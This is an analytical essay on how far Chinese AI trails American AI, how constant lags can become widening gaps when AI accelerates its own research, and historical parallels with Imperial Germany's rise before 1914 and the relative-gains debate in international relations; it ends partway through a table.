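Discovery involves many failures, and a follower can skip some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. A follower that knew which experiments had worked would not have to repeat the rest. But Chinese companies seem to divide their computing power similarly, so they are evidently doing a lot of their own research.

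Waiting also saves money. According to another estimate they cite, better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by about two-thirds each year. A company that arrives six months late could therefore reach the same capability with about 58% of the computing power the leader used.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, which is called "drafting". Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of better American models (distillation). They can also adopt methods that American companies have proven, read published research or steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

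Drafting may help explain how China keeps up with so few chips. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 16-fold difference is about two years of growth, far more than the actual lag. (A country's total computing power is only a rough guide to what one company can spend on one model.)

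But drafting only works behind a leader, so a follower that depends on it will find it hard to take the lead. It may also fall back if the leader hides its methods or stops releasing its best models.

Davidson acknowledges that most factories and manual workers are outside the United States, which gives followers another strength. China alone accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing.

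Much ordinary work also doesn't require the best model. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built websites for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, and $11.91 with Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot. It cost $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so American companies offer low prices too. One simple task shows little about harder work, such as AI research, where a small advantage in capability may matter more.

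### The divergence after the Industrial Revolution

There is also a historical counterexample to followers catching up. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which its Council of Economic Advisers published in January 2026, describes how most economies grew at similarly slow rates for centuries, until the industrialising countries pulled away. It discusses whether AI could cause a second divergence if it proves as transformative, and reports that some countries clearly lead in AI investment, performance and adoption.

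The paper has a political purpose. It presents the Trump administration's policies as the foundation of American dominance in AI, and it closes with the president's actions to keep the lead. It also acknowledges that AI's future impact is uncertain. National leads in investment and adoption show who is ahead today, but not whether followers will copy the results. Exporting American technology, one of the policies the paper promotes, could help them do so.

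Faster growth can widen the gap between a leader and a follower even if diffusion does not slow down. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's output per person 50 years late. If both grow at 0.1% a year, the leader is 5% richer. If both grow at 2%, the leader is 2.7 times as rich.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies over two centuries. Delays in adoption shrank, but rich and poor countries diverged in how intensively they used each technology. AI could follow the same pattern. People almost anywhere can open a chatbot, but automating a factory takes capital, reliable electricity and skilled managers.

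Low wages can delay automation too. If wages in one country are a quarter of those in another and the cost of a machine halves every two years, replacing the same worker becomes worthwhile four years later in the poorer country. China has more capital and engineers than most followers, so it may avoid much of the delay that poorer countries face.

### How a constant lag can mean a widening gap

A lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A gap is how much more the leader can do at the same moment. If the follower stays L years behind, and capability multiplies by G each year, the ratio between the leader and the follower is

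G^L.

| Lag | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 14 months | 3.6 | 15 | 215 |

Capability here has to be measured as a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. Most test scores do not meet this requirement.

If G stays constant, the leader and the follower grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant too. The ratio rises only while growth is speeding up, and it falls if growth later slows. To keep the ratio at 1.4 while G rises from 3 to 10, a follower would have to cut its lag from four months to less than two. At G = 100, it would have to be less than one month behind.

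This supports part of each side's case. A follower can copy as quickly as before and still fall further behind during an acceleration, but it recovers what it lost afterwards if its lag stays the same. Whether it is able to recover depends on what the leader does in the meantime.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through services the developer controls. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this comparison is often used as a proxy for comparing the two countries, although both countries produce both kinds.

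The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of how far open models trail. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also publish estimates. AISI's appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

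| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, general capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed, general capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed, hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
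| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month, while AISI's estimate for hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, fell. The results also depend on the task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

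AISI warned that its results did not extend to other capabilities or predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April. Kimi K3, released in July, showed how much the gap can differ between capabilities. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of building web pages. Less than a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

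A single comparison can give both a short lag and a large gap. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Analysts usually count the lag from the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, but new models often jump well past that score, and the gap includes the whole jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method on another index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

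Percentage gaps can also mislead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries at around 3%. If one model scores 97% on a test and another scores 94%, the gap is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

To see what a gap is worth in resources, the number of points has to be turned into something a country can use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a rough formula for the effective labour that AI can supply to research:

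C^γ × K,

where K is the computing power on which the models run, C is e^ECI, and γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3. With equal computing power, a lead of 8 points is worth 3 to 11 times as much AI labour. A country that also had 16 times the computing power would have roughly 50 to 180 times as much.

These figures only illustrate the scale. The estimates of γ come from older models, and several American companies share their country's computing power and use much of it to serve customers. Research also needs people and experiments, so 100 times the AI labour would not mean 100 times the progress. Still, a country whose best models are only months behind another's can be much further behind in what it can do with them.

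The race between companies has been closer. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI lost the top place to xAI in July 2025 and to Google in November and again in February 2026, and regained it the following month each time. Several of these six changes were smaller than the margin of error. All three are American, so the lead stayed in the United States throughout. Such competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it would not restrain a government that could direct all three companies.

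By late November 2026 there were some signs that China was falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation could stretch China's lag to nine months. The best American model scored 65 on the index that yaroslavvb had used in June, and the best Chinese model scored 47. This 18-point gap is twice the gap in June, but the index changed its methods in between, so the two are not directly comparable.

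### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

So far, followers have had to keep up with a leader whose research still depends heavily on people. If AI starts to accelerate AI research, G will rise, and the same lag will leave followers further behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own measures of AI's contribution to their work, several of which Cunningham and colleagues review. Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude, the company's AI system, made them about four times as productive. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

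None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and writing more code doesn't necessarily make the code better. The 100-fold increase must have started from a share of 1% or less, and it measures what OpenAI spent rather than what it got in return. An independent survey of technical workers by the research group METR found smaller self-reported gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. The companies also have a commercial interest in reporting impressive figures.

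Cunningham and colleagues use these data to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the increase in effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured as e^ECI. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

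To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the earlier one in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and human labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the feedback loops are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

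The conclusion depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the gain per point, neither of which outsiders can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the required gain per point would fall to about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. With the gains in METR's survey, each point would add only 2% to 4%, below both thresholds.

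The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a related danger with a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. The number can exceed 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without the number exceeding 1.

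An acceleration could also be confined to a few fields. AI may improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but more slowly at work that matters more to the wider economy. A country could then gain a large lead in AI research but only a small one in total output.

Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more research. This feedback loop favours the American companies, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Low Chinese prices may win customers, but they leave the Chinese companies less to spend on chips.

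Effective computing power combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that it would grow three times as fast by 2029. If that happened, under the formula for lags, a follower four months behind would face the same ratio as one a year behind today.

### Signs that leads had begun to widen

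A longer lag would be one sign, provided it appeared in many kinds of tests and lasted through several releases from each side, since a single new model can change the lag by months. The ratio matters more because it can rise while the lag stays the same. Analysts could watch for a rising ratio by tracking ECI points gained per year alongside the number of months between leader and follower.

If one company held the top ECI score by more than the margin of error through several rounds of releases, that would suggest its rivals could no longer copy its methods fast enough to catch up. A wider gap between open and closed models would be weaker evidence, because Chinese companies might have stopped releasing their best models openly.

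Experiments inside the companies could give earlier warning. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with older or newer models, then measure how much more the teams with newer models achieved per ECI point. A result that stayed above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would be a warning even if public scores were still rising at the usual pace.

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. A company that had automated its research might use its best model internally for months, so its lead would look smaller than it was. Rivals would also need to know when each company starts using a new model, how much computing power it devotes to research, and whether its country is gaining a larger share of the world's chips, factories and output.

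## Imperial Germany's growth and the coalition against it before 1914

Germany's economy grew faster than those of Britain and France for more than forty years before the First World War. By 1907 both countries had settled their main disputes abroad and drawn closer to each other and to Russia, which left Germany with Austria-Hungary as its only dependable ally. This is the best-documented case in which states may have combined against a rival's growth. German leaders also feared the growth of a rival, and by 1914 many of them expected Russia to become too strong for Germany within about three years.

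### How fast Germany grew

| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 1900 | 1913 | GDP growth a year, 1870–1913 | Population in millions, 1870 | 1913 | Steel in 1913, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% | 1.9% | 31 | 46 | 8 |
| France | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 38 | 41 | 5 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 2.8% | 39 | 65 | 18 |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 89 | 156 | 5 |
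| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% | 3.9% | 40 | 98 | 32 |

The manufacturing shares are estimates by the Swiss economic historian Paul Bairoch. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* includes those up to 1900. The figures for population and gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) follow Angus Maddison, who counted Russia within the later borders of the Soviet Union. The steel figures are rounded from standard production statistics.

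Historians reconstructed most of these numbers from incomplete records. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which prints Bairoch's estimates of industry per head, calls them far from perfect but reliable about basic trends. Estimates of Germany's share of world industry in 1913 range from Bairoch's 14.8% to 17.7% in a table on Fordham University's website. The same table puts Britain's share at 14%.

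The date at which Germany overtook Britain depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Germany's growth minus Britain's, in points a year | Germany passes Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.3 | Before 1870 |
| Steel | About 4 | Early 1890s |
| GDP | 0.9 | About 1907 |
| Manufacturing | 3.3 | About 1910 |
| Coal | 2.5 | About 1917, on earlier trends |

The dates for GDP, manufacturing and coal assume constant growth rates. The coal estimate extrapolates the trend between the early 1880s and the early 1900s in Fordham University's figures. A British minister judging by steel would have thought the transition was over before the coalition began to form, while one judging by coal would have thought in 1914 that it was still some years away.

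Germany also owed much of its lead to the size of its population. Its industrial output per head in 1913 was still about a quarter lower than Britain's, and Broadberry (2007) questions the common view that German manufacturing had overtaken Britain's. But total output probably mattered more to the balance of power than output per head, since it limited how many guns and ships a country could build.

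None of this brought Germany close to predominance, even within Europe. Its share of Europe's manufacturing output rose from 14% in 1880 to 21% in 1900. At that pace, it would have reached half around 1950. If Britain had stood aside, Germany would have outproduced the rest of the continent by about 1940. So the coalition, if it was a response to growth, formed decades before Germany could have matched the other European countries combined.

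### How the coalition formed

Germany's rise began suddenly. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, united most of the German states under its king, and took Alsace-Lorraine from France. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes the creation of this new state and the annexation as the most obvious shift in the balance of power. This shift in territory and population came before most of the growth shown in the tables.

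For twenty years no coalition formed against Germany. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879 and with Italy in 1882, and signed a secret treaty with Russia in 1887. France had no major ally. After Bismarck fell from power in 1890, his successors let the Russian treaty lapse. France and Russia then negotiated a military convention, which came into force in January 1894 and committed each to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other.

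*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) treats the alliance between republican France and autocratic Russia as close to an ideal case of balancing, since it grew out of the changes that a unified Germany had brought to Europe. The two countries had little else in common.

Britain joined the coalition later than France and Russia, and more loosely. It reached an agreement with France in April 1904, mainly over Egypt and Morocco, and one with Russia in August 1907 over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight, and neither was openly directed at Germany. In 1906 British and French officers began planning to fight a war together, and in 1912 the two navies divided the waters they would guard. Even so, at the start of August 1914 the British cabinet was still split over whether to enter the war.

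The coalition therefore consisted of separate deals between pairs of states. This was normal, since 86% of the alliances in a large dataset have only two members, according to the same 2026 post on alliance measures. The coalition took thirteen years to assemble, from 1894 to 1907, and its richest member never gave a firm promise.

### Growth, the fleet or the colonies?

Some British officials worried about German power in general. In a January 1907 memorandum, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office considered whether Germany was aiming at dominance or merely pursuing its interests without a clear plan, and concluded that Britain should respond in much the same way to either. Crowe thought it intolerable for one state to have both the strongest army and the strongest navy, but he did not object to German economic growth as such.

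Germany's growth alone does not easily explain the timing of the coalition against it. British ministers explored an alliance with Germany between 1898 and 1901, even though German industry had been gaining on Britain's for two decades. If growth had been their main concern, they should have been looking for partners against Germany.

A second explanation is how Germany used its resources. Naval laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to a large battle fleet, which could be used against Britain in a way the German army could not. In 1905 the German government also challenged France's growing influence in Morocco, hoping to show the French that British support was worthless. But Britain backed France, and the military planning followed within months.

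The third explanation is imperial. Britain had just fought a long war in South Africa and was defending colonies across the world against French and Russian rivals. The agreements of 1904 and 1907 dealt with those rivalries and, on their face, had nothing to do with Europe. Russia was readier to compromise after losing a war to Japan in 1905, but it still threatened the approaches to British India. On this reading, Britain signed the 1907 agreement at least partly to placate a large and growing power, which would mean it was accommodating Russia rather than balancing against Germany.

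*Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, a thesis by Frendem (2016), offers a geographical account that covers some of the same ground. Frendem argues that each great power faces two kinds of threat: a potential hegemon that could subjugate everyone, and neighbours that could take something from that power in particular. The loss of Alsace-Lorraine was a threat of the second kind, and Frendem describes it as the obsession of French foreign policy for the next 47 years. An offshore state such as Britain has no such neighbours. It mainly needs to stop the continental powers from forming an alliance strong enough to afford a great navy as well as their armies. It can do this by promising support to some and threatening others.

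These accounts overlap, because growth paid for the fleet. A Germany that had grown as slowly as France could hardly have maintained Europe's most powerful army and built the world's second-largest navy. Growth therefore helps explain why the colonial settlements turned into preparation for war, but it does less to explain why they began. France had wanted allies since 1871, a diplomatic decision in Berlin made Russia available as an ally, and Britain at first wanted to reduce its imperial burdens.

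### The faster grower that nobody opposed

The United States grew faster than Germany throughout this period. Its economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s by Maddison's estimates, and it became the largest manufacturer around 1893, judging by the trend in Bairoch's estimates. If its share of world manufacturing had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached half by about 1940. By this measure, the United States was closer to predominance in the world than Germany was to predominance in Europe.

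Yet no coalition formed against the United States. Britain gave way to it in disputes over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, control of a future Central American canal in 1901 and Alaska's boundary in 1903. Britain also reduced its naval forces in American waters, partly to keep more ships at home.

A growth gap alone was not enough to produce a coalition, or the United States should have faced one before Germany did. The most likely reason it did not is distance. The United States had a small army and was separated from the other great powers by an ocean, so its industry posed little immediate danger to Britain or France. Frendem argues that, in general, water greatly limits states' ability to threaten one another, although he tested his theory on European politics, not this case. A conflict with the United States would also have left Britain more exposed to Germany, and Britain could not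 easily have defended Canada.

The outcome of the First World War depended partly on this difference. The coalition that had formed to contain Germany lost Russia after the revolutions of 1917, and France and Britain were close to exhaustion. The United States, whose growth nobody had tried to restrain, helped them win with money, supplies and eventually troops.

The coalition's members also did very little to slow Germany's growth. By 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. A group of British politicians campaigned for tariffs from 1903, partly because of German competition, but the party associated with tariffs lost the 1906 election heavily. British banks and insurers kept serving German merchants.

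France acted on Russia's growth rate rather than Germany's. French investors lent Russia large sums, some of which paid for railways that would carry its army to the German frontier. In *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, Mulligan and Levy treat such loans, like trade deals and military force, as tools of great-power politics. They argue that growing interdependence made peace easier in some ways, because it raised the cost of a general war, but also helped create conditions that made one more likely after 1911.

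So the three powers prepared to resist Germany's existing strength and helped one another grow stronger, while their trade with Germany continued to add to the growth that supposedly alarmed them. Their coalition looks more like a response to the power Germany already had, and to how Germany seemed likely to use it, than to how fast that power was growing.

### Testing the static model on the alliances

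Before 1914 Europe had about half a dozen great powers, flexible alliances and no common ruler, much like the setting in balance-of-power models. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914*, used this period to test their model. They warned that any abstract assumptions about complex politics must partly conflict with what we believe to be true. A useful test of the model is therefore whether it helps explain what states did, even though some of its assumptions are false.

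The model predicts that states will choose alliances by what those alliances contribute to their survival. Niou and his colleagues derived a value for each coalition from the concept of system stability, the condition in which no state can be eliminated. They concluded that the actual alliances between 1871 and 1914 were consistent with these values. The results also fitted the roles that historians usually give to Germany, as the central power surrounded by potential enemies, and to Britain, as the balancer that could tip the scales. (The book's theoretical chapters found a "fundamental conflict" between these two concepts, Ordeshook and colleagues note.)

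Bairoch's figures can show roughly how such a test works. Suppose each state's share of world manufacturing in 1900 stands for its resources. Austria-Hungary had 4.7% and Italy 2.5%, so the six European powers held 54.5% between them, and a winning coalition needed more than 27.25%:

| Coalition | Combined share in 1900 |
|---|---|
| Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy | 20.4% |
| France and Russia | 15.6% |
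| France, Russia and Britain | 34.1% |
| Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Britain | 38.9% |

Either continental alliance could win with Britain's support, but not without it. Every state was also essential, since even Italy could turn a losing coalition of Britain and France, with 25.3%, into a winning one. By the theorem on system stability, all six should have been safe.

However, the result depends on the year and the measure used. With the shares for 1880, the same calculation makes Italy inessential, because no losing coalition could win by adding it. The other powers should then have been able to divide Italy up, but none of them tried. Italy's manufacturing was evidently a poor measure of its value as an ally. Armies, geography or population would give different results, so any claim that alliances were consistent with the model depends on how resources are measured.

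The next chapter, *European conflict resolution, 1875–1914* (2010 in the online edition), moves from alliances to disputes. States have reason to threaten and bargain for small advantages even in a stable system, and the chapter examines whether actual transfers of resources stayed within limits that allowed every state to survive.

The political scientist Partha Chatterjee argued that flexible alliances keep a system stable only if its main members can all gain at the expense of outsiders. Niou and his colleagues reply that the great powers can make the necessary adjustments among themselves. The agreements of 1904 and 1907 seem to support Chatterjee, at least on the surface, because Britain, France and Russia made peace with one another largely by dividing influence over Egypt, Morocco and Persia.

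*Summary and conclusions* (2010) concludes that the idea of national self-interest producing a stable system has both an empirical and a theoretical foundation. The theory's clearest success is that no great power lost its sovereignty between 1871 and 1914, although Russia suffered a serious defeat and a revolution. But the period ends just before a war that broke up Austria-Hungary and overthrew the governments of Germany and Russia, and a theory of system stability would have much more difficulty passing a test that included the next four years.

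Agreement with the static model is also no evidence that states balanced against growth, and may even count slightly against that claim. A sequence of alliances can fit the distribution of resources in each year without any state having looked ahead. Evidence of balancing against growth would have to show states choosing allies that made sense given the resources they expected later, but not given those they had at the time.

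### Germany's fear of Russia

Germany in turn worried about Russia's growing strength. In 1914 Russia approved a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and new railways would let it mobilise faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France within about six weeks, before Russia was ready, so even a modest improvement in Russian railways could ruin the plan.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the origins of the war, historians have found that after the emperor met his military chiefs in December 1912, the German press published a surge of articles claiming that Russia would start a war in 1917 unless Germany struck first. The notes also report the historian John Röhl's more controversial view that Germany had already decided on war in November 1912 and that the December meeting considered postponing it. The German foreign secretary recalled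 that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged a preventive war in the spring of 1914, but that recollection dates from after the war, when blame had become a political matter.

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* builds a general theory on this fear. It argues that a major war is most likely when a militarily dominant state expects to decline. According to Wikisum, a site that summarises works of political science, 1914 both inspired the theory and serves as its test case. In this account, German leaders deliberately provoked a crisis that would lead to war with Russia and arranged for Russia to seem responsible.

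The theory also distinguishes three paths to war for a declining state. The state may want war, it may prefer war to the status quo but accept concessions if it can get them, or it may prefer peace but provoke a crisis and then fight to avoid looking weak. Fearon's reading of 1914, in which German leaders at first hoped that Russia would give way, is closer to the last two. The evidence that Germans feared Russia's growth is strong, but it is much harder to establish which of these motives that fear produced, because the same threats and ultimatums fit all three.

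Critics have attacked the case from several sides. In an essay for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war and that unrest at home and fear of Russian rearmament drove it to fight. Trachtenberg found many of Fischer's readings of the documents overdrawn and rejected the claim that domestic pressure had pushed Germany towards expansion, but he accepted the standard view that preventive thinking played a part. Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker replied that Trachtenberg's essay was interesting but flawed.

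Others put more of the blame on Britain. According to Keck (2014), the political scientist Christopher Layne argues that the war resulted from Britain's refusal to adjust the status quo as Germany rose. Alexandroff, Rosecrance and Stein note that scholars also disagree about the distribution of power before the war, with some attributing the war to an imbalance and others to a balance that was too even.

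In Maddison's figures, Russia grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany over the whole period. Fordham University's index of industrial production, however, implies that Russian industry grew about 1.5 points a year faster than Germany's between the early 1870s and the years just before the war. But Russian industry was so much smaller that, at this pace, it would have needed between 40 and 80 years to catch up.

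When German leaders worried about 1917, they therefore feared a scheduled jump in Russia's military strength, backed by a vast population that might one day be much more productive, rather than a projection of total output. The schedule gave them a deadline, which ordinary growth rarely does. Russia's programme is also hard to reconcile with Debs and Monteiro's argument that a visible build-up will not happen if it is large enough to provoke an attack, because the programme was no secret and Russia still went ahead. Russian leaders may have thought an attack unlikely, or believed that weakness was more dangerous.

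France and Russia had strengthened their alliance partly to contain Germany. As they did, German leaders became more afraid of what would happen if they waited. A coalition that takes several years to catch up with a powerful state can give that state a reason to fight before the coalition has caught up.

### What slow growth allowed

The case suggests that states can form a coalition long before a rival becomes predominant, but it also shows that doing so may take more than a decade. Between 1894 and 1907, while the coalition took shape, Germany's manufacturing grew by about 40% relative to the rest of Europe's, if the trend of the late nineteenth century held. If Germany's growth rate had been 8 percentage points a year higher than the rest of Europe's, its relative manufacturing output would have almost tripled over the same period, and with a gap of 50 points it would have grown more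 than 600-fold.

The coalition could start slowly because Germany's resources grew only about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of Europe's. With that gap, a coalition that needs thirteen years can begin when its target holds as much as 42% of all resources. If the gap were 50 points, it would have to begin when the target held about 0.15%.

Slow growth also gave governments time to change their minds. Britain considered an alliance with Germany until 1901, and within six years it had come to terms with Germany's two main opponents. Germany held 21% of European manufacturing in 1900. If it had outgrown the others by 50 percentage points a year, it would have reached half in less than three years, before Britain had finished changing course.

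British leaders watched Germany lay down battleships and challenge France in Morocco, and they responded to those acts more readily than to statistics on its growth. An actor that grew much faster might pass through the same stages of growth before it had built a fleet or provoked a crisis, so its rivals would have only forecasts to act on.

Faster growth would also have changed the war itself. A gap of 2.6 points, even if it had persisted through the fighting, would have improved Germany's position relative to the rest of Europe by only 11% in four years. The two sides fought with roughly the economic base they had in 1914, plus whatever outside help they could get. With a gap of 50 points, a state that could protect its industry and keep growing would have multiplied its relative resources more than sevenfold in the same four years. A coalition that started such a war with a comfortable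 majority of resources could become the weaker side well before the war ended.

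## Why states may refuse gains that compound in a rival's favour

Britain and Russia kept trading with Germany before 1914 even as German power alarmed them. All three gained from the trade. Political scientists disagree about whether a state should accept such a bargain when its partner gains more. The dispute is about relative gains, meaning what an actor gains compared with a rival, rather than how much it gains overall.

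In the 1980s, scholars known as liberal institutionalists argued that states care mainly about their own gains, and that cooperation fails largely because partners may cheat. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that a state may turn down a profitable agreement even if it expects its partner to keep it, because the agreement would strengthen a partner that may later become an enemy. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind others, even if they do not all want to get ahead.

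Grieco put the argument into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V).

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. The deal is worth taking if U, its overall value to the state, is above zero. If a deal gives a leader 6 and a follower 4, the follower's U is 4 − 2k, so it accepts if k is below 2. Grieco expects k to vary with circumstances but to stay above zero even between allies.

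Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that this formula conflicts with a blunter rule in the same article, that a state will stay out of any arrangement in which its partner gains more. If the state gains 25 and its partner 60, it would refuse the deal under the rule but accept it under the formula with k at 0.7, because U is then positive (25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5). Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state that would otherwise be destroyed by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

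### The number of rivals and the usefulness of force

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose, for example, that a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others, and that a deal gives the leader 6 and the follower 4. With only two states, the follower gains less than the leader. If there is also a third state that has no part in the deal and gains nothing, the leader and the third state gain 3 on average, so the follower comes out ahead and accepts the deal however much weight (k) it gives to relative gains.

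In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argues that the result still depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

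Giving the other actors' gains equal weight is doubtful when one actor is outgrowing the rest. If the follower gives nine tenths of the weight to the leader's gain and one tenth to the bystander's, it compares its own gain of 4 with a weighted average of 5.4, and it refuses if k is above about 2.9. Snidal's reassurance weakens as the leader pulls away, because the others have less reason to spread their worry evenly.

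Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this with how economists study firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, even though they behave differently.

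In the same way, a state that cares only about its own welfare will worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack. Suppose conquering the follower would be worth 30 to the leader, and the deal would raise the leader's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Before subtracting the leader's losses from war, an attack is worth 15 without the deal and 18 with it. If those losses would be 16, the deal makes an attack worthwhile, and the follower may do better to refuse. If they would be 25, an attack isn't worthwhile even with the deal, so the follower can accept its gain of 4 and ignore the leader's gain of 6.

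On this view, k is low between states with nuclear weapons, at least while those weapons still deter. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. For example, a leader could use its advantage to cut a follower off from essential goods without fighting.

### When both sides reinvest

The examples so far count only the immediate gains from a deal. Suppose that the leader reinvests its gain of 6 at 20% a year, compounded continuously, and the follower reinvests its gain of 4 at 5%. After ten years, the gains are 44.3 and 6.6. If the follower judges the deal by that outcome, it accepts only if k is below 6.6/37.7, or about 0.17. A follower with a k of 1 would accept the deal if it judged by immediate gains, but refuse if it judged by gains after ten years.

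In general, the follower accepts if k is below

1 / (r × e^(gT) − 1),

where r is the leader's initial gain divided by the follower's, g is the growth gap and T is the number of years the follower looks ahead. (If r × e^(gT) is 1 or less, the follower gains at least as much as the leader and accepts at any k.)

| Years ahead | Growth of the leader's gain | Growth of the follower's gain | Follower accepts if k is below |
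|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 2 |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 0.17 |
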